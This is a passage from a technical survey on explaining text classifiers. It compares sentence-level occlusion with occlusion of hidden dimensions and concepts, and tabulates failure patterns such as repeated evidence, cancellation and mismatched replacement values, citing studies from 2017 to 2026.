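To test faithfulness, COCKATIEL removed and added concepts in a RoBERTa classifier of film reviews. Doing this in order of Sobol ranking changed the output faster than a random order, and much faster than the reverse order. This supports the ranking, although the test uses the same kind of masking as the ranking. COCKATIEL didn't test whether the words it linked to a concept affected the classifier's output through that concept. The concepts were also named by hand, and the paper acknowledges that another person might choose different names.

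### Successors in 2025 and 2026

Concepts can reproduce the hidden vectors well but miss what the classifier uses, because a large, constant activity can matter more to the reconstruction than a small difference that determines the class. Later methods address this problem. *FACE* (2025) keeps non-negative matrix factorization but adds a penalty when the classifier's predictions from the reconstructed vectors differ from its original ones. *Contrastive Concept Importance* (2026), on image classifiers, scores concepts by their effect on the margin between two classes, which shows why the classifier chose one over the other. *Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery* (2025) trains a new text classifier whose final linear layer receives only concept activations. This makes the last step easy to explain, but the method can't explain an existing classifier's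 decision.

*Unveiling Decision-Making in LLMs for Text Classification* (Le Bail, Dentan and colleagues, 2025) presents ClassifSAE, the closest successor for existing text classifiers. ClassifSAE trains a small classifier alongside a sparse autoencoder to reproduce the original model's decisions from some of the autoencoder's units. A penalty discourages units from being active in more than a tenth of the sentences.

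Le Bail and colleagues compared it with four other methods on seven models and four datasets, with 20 concepts each. Here are the averages over the datasets for two models. The flip rate is the share of predictions that change when a concept is removed from sentences where it is active, and coherence measures how similar those sentences are to one another:

| Method | BERT: flip rate | BERT: coherence | Llama 8B: flip rate | Llama 8B: coherence |
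|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent component analysis | 2.5% | 0.01 | 3.7% | 0.04 |
| ConceptSHAP | 6.6% | 0.25 | 2.4% | 0.39 |
| HI-Concept | 29.7% | 0.18 | 7.3% | 0.10 |
| Ordinary sparse autoencoder | 2.0% | 0.31 | 16.0% | 0.07 |
| ClassifSAE | 9.9% | 0.45 | 17.6% | 0.37 |

HI-Concept's training directly rewards concepts that affect the output, which helps explain its high flip rate on BERT. But its concepts were less coherent than ClassifSAE's on both models, so the most influential concepts weren't the easiest to describe. The comparison did not include COCKATIEL. Le Bail and colleagues say that few methods yet link concepts to both the input sentence and the output.

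In *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, Sharma (2026) tested both links in one image classifier. Sharma blurred the part of a picture where a feature was most active and recorded the feature's activity and the class scores. In a separate test, Sharma set the feature to zero inside the network. Sharma used random regions and random features as controls, and also rebuilt the hidden vector without removing any feature to measure how much the reconstruction alone changed the output. A sentence-by-concept analysis needs that baseline whenever it passes reconstructed vectors back to the classifier.

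*Interpreto* (Poché, Mullor and colleagues, 2025) describes a software library that covers most of the steps, including sentence occlusion, non-negative matrix factorization and sparse autoencoders. In the version described, concept importance comes from gradients, and the paper lists compatibility with the library's occlusion tools as planned. An analyst using that version would have to write the code for a sentence-by-concept table, mainly to save the hidden vector from each leave-one-out run and fit the same concepts to all of them.

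## When the two answers conflict and how to find the cause

Suppose the staff sentence has the highest sentence score in the hotel review and coordinate 305 has the highest dimension score. These two results are compatible on their own, because one ranks sentences and the other ranks coordinates. They conflict if removing the staff sentence leaves coordinate 305 almost unchanged, because the top sentence then doesn't act through the top dimension. In an earlier layer, the restoration test would also show this, since putting the top dimensions back would recover little of the lost logit.

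The methods also conflict when one finds a strong cause and the other finds none. For example, every sentence might score close to zero while one hidden dimension has a score large enough to flip the decision. The analyst should define "strong" before looking at the scores. One option is to require a score that would move the logit at least a quarter of the way to the decision threshold, which is about 0.53 for the hotel review.

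The small examples below assume weights of 1, no constant in the head and zero as the replacement value, unless they specify something else.

### Repeated evidence

Some classifiers pool by taking, for each dimension, its largest value at any text position. Suppose that two sentences each set such a max-pooled dimension to 3 and that it is zero everywhere else:

| Removed | Dimension's value | Logit | Score |
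|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3 | 3 | |
| Sentence A | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Sentence B | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Both sentences | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| The dimension itself | 0 | 0 | 3 |

Removing one sentence at a time reveals no cause in the text, while the hidden dimension accounts for the whole logit. Removing both sentences together resolves the conflict. The analyst can then say that either sentence is enough to maintain the effect, but not that either is necessary.

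Partial repetition is easier to miss. If sentence B sets the dimension to only 2, removing A lowers the logit by 1 and removing B still does nothing. The analyst would report one modest effect, although removing both sentences would lower the logit by 3.

The hidden dimension can help find the pair. One run on the full text gives the dimension's value at every position before pooling, so the analyst can see which sentences contain values close to the maximum. Attention may have carried those values from another sentence, so the analyst still needs to delete both sentences together.

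In *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders*, Dugan, McDougall and colleagues (2026) built detectors of AI-written text that pool in this way. The detectors' hidden dimensions are sparse autoencoder units, called features. One feature activates on the word "potential" and raises the logit for "AI-written" by an average of 0.515 on peer reviews. If a review used the word in four sentences, deleting one of them would probably change the feature's pooled value very little.

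### Repeated coding

Suppose one sentence sets two hidden dimensions to 3, and the head uses the larger value as the logit. Removing the sentence lowers the logit from 3 to 0, so the sentence scores 3. Setting only one dimension to zero leaves the logit at 3, because the other dimension is still 3, so each dimension scores 0. Setting both to zero lowers the logit by 3.

Duplication can't hide an effect when the head is an ordinary linear one. If the head gave each copy a weight of 0.5, each would score 1.5, and the two scores would add up to the sentence's 3. But a linear head can spread an effect across many dimensions. If 300 dimensions contribute 0.01 each, the sentence still scores 3 and no single dimension looks important. Removing the dimensions together distinguishes spreading from duplication. The joint effect matches the sum of the separate scores when the effect is spread out, and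 exceeds it when the dimensions duplicate one another.

*Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) reports a clear case of duplication in a small network that classifies digits. Removing two hidden units together made the network misclassify more than half of the examples of one digit that it had classified correctly with either unit removed alone.

Sharma's experiment on aircraft images shows how large the gap between the two methods can be. Blurring the area around a feature's most active location lowered the correct class's logit by 4.503 on average and changed 22% of the predictions. Setting the feature to zero across the whole image lowered the logit by 0.098 and changed no predictions. Blurring a random area of the same size lowered it by 1.074, so the amount of blur explains only part of the gap.

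Sharma's explanation is that the evidence is distributed over several features and locations. But the blur also removed everything else in an area covering up to 9 of the 49 locations, including details unrelated to the chosen feature. Removing all the features that the blur weakened would show how much of the 4.503 passes through them. Sharma suggests removing groups of related features as future work.

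To test for duplication, the dimensions removed together have to be relevant to the same text. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) studied GPT-2 features that each respond to a particular name. Removing one feature lowered the margin between the right and wrong names by an average of 0.67 logits on prompts where its name was the answer, and had almost no effect on other prompts. Removing fifteen together left the model correct on 98% of the prompts, so the paper concludes that the features contribute to the answer but aren't necessary. This is weak evidence of duplication, though, because most of the fifteen probably had no role in any given prompt.

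Testing every pair of 768 coordinates would take 294,528 runs per text. A more practical first step is to find the coordinates that change most when the sentence is removed and occlude them as a group.

Compensation by later layers can look the same as repeated coding, because replacing one dimension has little effect in both cases. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) interprets recovery after a feature's removal as a sign that other features compensate, and compares each feature with a random one of similar average activation. The analyst can distinguish the two causes by recording the other dimensions before and after the removal. Dimensions that duplicate the information already carry it when the classifier processes the full text, whereas those that compensate change only after the removal.

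### Cancellation

Suppose a sentence raises two dimensions from 0 to 2, and their weights are 1 and −1. The sentence adds 2 to the logit through the first dimension and subtracts 2 through the second, so its score is 0, although the dimension scores are +2 and −2. The sentence's row in the sentence-by-dimension table shows both changes, while the sentence score gives only their sum.

If the dimensions are stream coordinates, the row doesn't show whether the sentence has two opposing effects. Rotating both the shift and the weights clockwise by 45 degrees turns the sentence's shift of (2, 2) into about (2.83, 0). Only one coordinate now changes, and its weight is zero, so there are no longer two effects that cancel.

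Deleting each clause of the sentence separately can be a better test. For "The food was superb, though we waited an hour", scores of about +2 and −2 would show that the praise and the complaint offset each other. If both clauses score near zero, the change that the sentence makes probably doesn't affect the head's output.

Cancellation also means that removing more dimensions can do less damage. de Senneville, Bou and colleagues (2026), in *Are In-Context Images Worth 10 Dimensions?*, found this in Ministral 3, a model that processes both images and text. The model saw three labelled images from each of three classes and then classified a new image, with an accuracy of 82.4%. They trained a projection to find 128 directions in the model's hidden vectors that help to separate the classes, and ranked them by strength. Here are the changes in accuracy after removing some of them:

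| Directions removed | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|
| Top 15 | −12.9 |
| All 128 | −11.4 |
| The other 113 only | +1.6 |
| 128 random directions | −1.9 |

The 113 weaker directions seem to push the model slightly away from the right answer, so removing them too offsets some of the damage from removing the top 15. A gap of 1.5 points could be chance, since each figure is an average over about 1,000 tasks. Doubling the activity along the 113 directions gives stronger evidence, because it lowered accuracy by about 3 points with three, four or five examples per class. According to the paper's text, removing all 128 also did less damage than removing the top 15 with two examples per class, but the reported losses are 11.3 points for all 128 and 10.8 for the top 15.

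An analyst who removes only the largest group could therefore underestimate its strongest members. Reporting the effects of several nested groups, such as the top 5, 15, 50 and 128, would reveal this.

### Mismatched scope

Analysts often average dimension scores over a dataset but compute sentence scores for one text. Suppose dimension A adds 4 to the logit in one text out of ten and nothing in the others, while dimension B adds 1 in every text. Their average scores are 0.4 and 1, so B ranks first.

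In a review where dimension A is active, the sentence that activates it scores 4, the highest in the review. Because A's average score across the dataset is low, this sentence seems to act through a minor dimension. Recomputing the dimension scores for this review alone gives 4 for A and 1 for B, which resolves the conflict. The average is correct for the dataset, but it doesn't measure A's effect on this review.

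An average can also combine texts or tasks in which a dimension has opposite effects. When de Senneville and colleagues removed all 128 directions with two examples per class, accuracy on an image classification test fell by 11.0 points, but accuracy at judging whether two images matched rose by 6.5. The average change over the two tasks is −2.25 points, which reflects neither the drop nor the gain.

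The two interventions can also differ in how much of the text they cover. Replacing a neuron's value only at the word "rate" affects fewer positions than deleting the whole seven-token complaint. If the neuron is active at all seven tokens, the analyst should replace its value at all seven before calling its effect small.

### Mismatched replacement values

Deleting a sentence compares the review with a shorter review. Replacing a coordinate with zero compares it with a hidden vector that may not correspond to any review. Suppose that the top sentence raises dimension B from 0 to 2 and leaves dimension A at 5, close to its usual value:

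| Dimension | Value in the full text | Dataset mean | Value without the sentence | Score with zero | Score with mean | Score with value from the shorter text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 4.8 | 5 | 5 | 0.2 | 0 |
| B | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

When the occluded hidden dimensions are set to zero, dimension A ranks first, but the sentence doesn't affect the classifier's output through A. When they are set to their mean values instead, dimension B ranks first and the two answers no longer conflict.

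The last column uses the same comparison as the sentence score, so it is the best choice for explaining that score. But it has to be recomputed for each sentence, so it can't provide a general ranking of dimensions.

The conflict may also come from how the sentence is occluded in the text. Suppose a classifier subtracts 1 from the logit when a review falls below a certain length, and the longest sentence is the only one whose deletion makes the review that short. That sentence's occlusion score then includes an extra point because of its length. Replacing the sentence with an equal number of mask tokens would keep the review's length the same and remove this point.

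The analyst should change one replacement at a time and see which ranking changes. If only the dimension ranking changes, the conflict probably comes from the value that replaced the hidden dimensions. If only the sentence ranking changes, it probably comes from how the analyst removed the text. If neither changes, the analyst should look for another cause.

### Studies that change the text and the hidden vectors

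There is very little direct evidence on how often the two methods agree. Li and colleagues used separate models for words and dimensions, and most later studies of a single classifier changed concepts in the text instead of deleting sentences.

Dugan and colleagues made the closest comparison. They took 500 human-written and 500 AI-written documents from each of two datasets: COLING, which covers many kinds of text, and PRDB, a collection of peer reviews. For each active feature, they measured the effect of setting it to zero. They also had a language model use the feature's description to rewrite the document, removing only that feature, and ran the detector on the rewrite. They then averaged both effects over documents and compared them across features.

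They tested three detectors. One used ready-made features of an ordinary language model, another used features adjusted to the texts in the task, and the third used features of a model fine-tuned to detect AI-written text. These are the results for features whose descriptions predicted their activity well:

| Dataset and features | Shift in the target feature | Shift in other features | Effects with the same sign | Rank correlation |
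|---|---|---|---|---|
| COLING, ready-made | 0.38 | 0.12 | 59.9% | 0.41 |
| COLING, adjusted | 0.37 | 0.14 | 80.8% | 0.54 |
| COLING, fine-tuned model | 0.63 | 0.27 | 73.2% | 0.62 |
| PRDB, ready-made | 0.63 | 0.07 | 89.2% | 0.81 |
| PRDB, adjusted | 0.55 | 0.12 | 92.4% | 0.80 |
| PRDB, fine-tuned model | 0.74 | 0.14 | 99.1% | 0.80 |

The two interventions agreed well on peer reviews but only moderately on the more varied texts. One reason may be that rewriting changed other features as well as the target. It also left part of the target in place, if a shift of 1 on the normalized scale means complete removal. For the fine-tuned model on COLING, with all features included, rewriting moved the target by 0.25 and the other features by 0.22, so the edit was hardly specific to its target.

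These are averages for each feature, so they don't show whether the methods would agree on a single document. A rewrite can also remove a feature from every sentence at once, which avoids the problem that repeated evidence would cause for sentence deletion.

Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026) found much worse agreement in *LIBERTy*. They used a language model to write medical forum posts from lists of symptoms, then changed a symptom and had the model write the post again with the same narrator and structure. For four open models that predicted the disease, they compared the effect of the new text with the effect of erasing the symptom from the hidden vectors with LEACE.

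The agreement score measures how often the two interventions put pairs of changes in the same order for a given post. It averaged 0.46, where 1 is perfect and random guessing would give about 0.5. A method that instead looked up similar posts with the desired symptom averaged 0.75 across five models on the same dataset, so the task itself doesn't explain the poor result.

The results looked better when averaged over the dataset. For one fine-tuned classifier, DeBERTa, erasure and rewriting shared two of their three most important symptoms, although erasure scored only 0.42 on single posts. This overlap could be chance, since a random ranking of eight symptoms would match at least two of the top three 29% of the time. The interventions also differed in scope, since changing one symptom in the text could alter others that depended on it, while LEACE erasure targeted one symptom but may have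 removed information about related ones.

For the *CEBaB* benchmark, Abraham, D'Oosterlink and colleagues (2022) asked people to edit 2,299 restaurant reviews, changing only what each review said about food, service, ambiance or noise. Removing positive comments about food lowered the star rating predicted by a BERT classifier by an average of 0.82 stars, while removing positive comments about noise lowered it by 0.23.

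Abraham and colleagues compared these edits with several explanation methods. One of them, INLP, repeatedly trains a linear classifier to detect a concept in the hidden vector and removes the direction it uses. INLP tied for best at matching the direction of the change in the text classifier's outputs, but not the size of the change. Most methods did worse than finding another review with the desired aspect ratings.

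De Cao and colleagues masked both inputs and hidden vectors in one BERT sentiment classifier. They could mask 67.6% of the hidden vectors and just under half of the input tokens without lowering its F1 score. But they masked whole vectors rather than individual dimensions, and these percentages don't show whether the remaining tokens and vectors carried the same evidence.

### An experiment that would fill the gap

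None of these studies deletes sentences and replaces single hidden dimensions in the same texts, then tests whether the two methods identify the same cause. The experiment would be fairly simple:

1. Fine-tune a classifier on hotel reviews with several random seeds, and set aside 1,000 reviews of five to fifteen sentences.
2. Score every sentence by deletion and by replacement with mask tokens. Score the neurons in one late layer with their means and with values from other reviews.
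3. Mask the top sentence, restore the ten highest-scoring neurons, and record how much of the lost logit returns. Masking keeps the text positions aligned.
4. Repeat the restoration with ten random neurons of similar activation, and with the ten neurons that masking the sentence changed most.
5. In each review where the methods conflict, run the deciding tests and record which cause they support.

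The main result would be the share of reviews in which the top neurons recover more of the logit than the random ones. If this share is close to one half, the two rankings usually reflect different causes. If the neurons that changed most recover much more of the logit than the top neurons, the sentence's effect passes through this layer, but the dimension scores don't show which neurons carry it.

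The experiment also needs cases with a known answer, which the researchers could create by adding a paraphrase of the highest-scoring sentence to each review. If the classifier treats the paraphrase as repeated evidence, the original sentence's occlusion score should fall, while the score for occluding both together should stay high. If the diagnostic procedure can't detect these planted repetitions, it shouldn't be trusted to find natural ones.

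### When both methods agree

Agreement can be misleading too. Suppose two sentences each set the same two dimensions to 3, and the classifier's logit is the largest value. Removing either sentence or either dimension leaves the logit at 3, so both methods give every part a score of zero, although removing both sentences or both dimensions lowers the logit to 0.

Both methods can also find the same strong effect and lead to the wrong explanation. In the classifier that penalizes short reviews, suppose one hidden dimension tracks length. Deleting a sentence lowers the logit by 1, replacing the dimension's value lowers it by 1, and restoring that value after the deletion returns the logit to its original level. The three results agree, but the logit fell because the review got shorter, not because of what the sentence said. Replacing the sentence with a neutral one of equal length would show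 this, because the logit would not fall. Other reactions to off-distribution inputs can mislead both methods in the same way.

Researchers face a similar problem when they use occlusion to judge other methods. *How Important Is a Neuron?* (2018) compares several importance scores for hidden units with the effect of removing each unit. It warns that the removal test artificially favours one score, the unit's activation multiplied by the gradient. This is probably because the product estimates the effect of setting the unit to zero, so the score and the test share a reference point. Abraham and colleagues note that earlier comparisons mostly correlated explanation methods with one another, without an independent standard.

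Agreement between sentence occlusion and hidden-dimension occlusion is more convincing when the two methods could have failed in different ways. The agreement should hold with different replacements for both the sentences and the dimensions, and at least some of the texts should contain a planted sentence with a known effect.

### Choosing a test

The analyst should start with the tests that take the least work. Without running the model again, the analyst can check that both sets of scores use the same text, class and output, and can build the sentence-by-dimension table. If the classifier has a linear head, trying other replacement values also needs no new runs. Joint removals should come last because there are so many possible groups.

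A quick check can show whether searching for groups is worthwhile. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) removed random sets of input features and correlated the changes in output with the sums of the removed features' scores. The sets ranged from one feature to about 80% of them, and the tests included a sentiment classifier. A low correlation suggests repeated evidence or another interaction, either between sentences or between hidden dimensions, depending on which were removed.

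Several causes can occur in one text, so a positive result on one test doesn't rule out the others.

| Pattern | Symptom | Deciding test | Permitted conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated evidence | Sentences score near zero, but a dimension is strong | Remove the similar sentences together | Any one of these sentences can maintain the effect |
| Repeated coding | A sentence is strong, but each dimension scores near zero | Remove the dimensions together; the effect exceeds the sum of their scores | These dimensions can stand in for one another |
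| Spread-out coding | A sentence is strong, but each dimension scores near zero | Remove the dimensions together; the effect matches the sum of their scores | Many dimensions each contribute a little |
| Cancellation | A sentence scores near zero, but it shifts strong dimensions with opposite effects | Inspect the separate shifts, then delete each clause | The sentence has opposing effects, if the clauses do |
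| Mismatched scope | A dataset ranking of dimensions doesn't fit the sentence scores for one text | Recompute both for that text and the same positions | The dataset average doesn't describe this decision |
| Mismatched replacement | A ranking changes when the replacement changes | Change one replacement at a time, then use the same comparison for both methods | Each score holds only relative to its replacement |
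| Shared fault | Both methods agree | Use different replacements, joint removals and planted sentences | Agreement supports a common cause only if it survives these tests |
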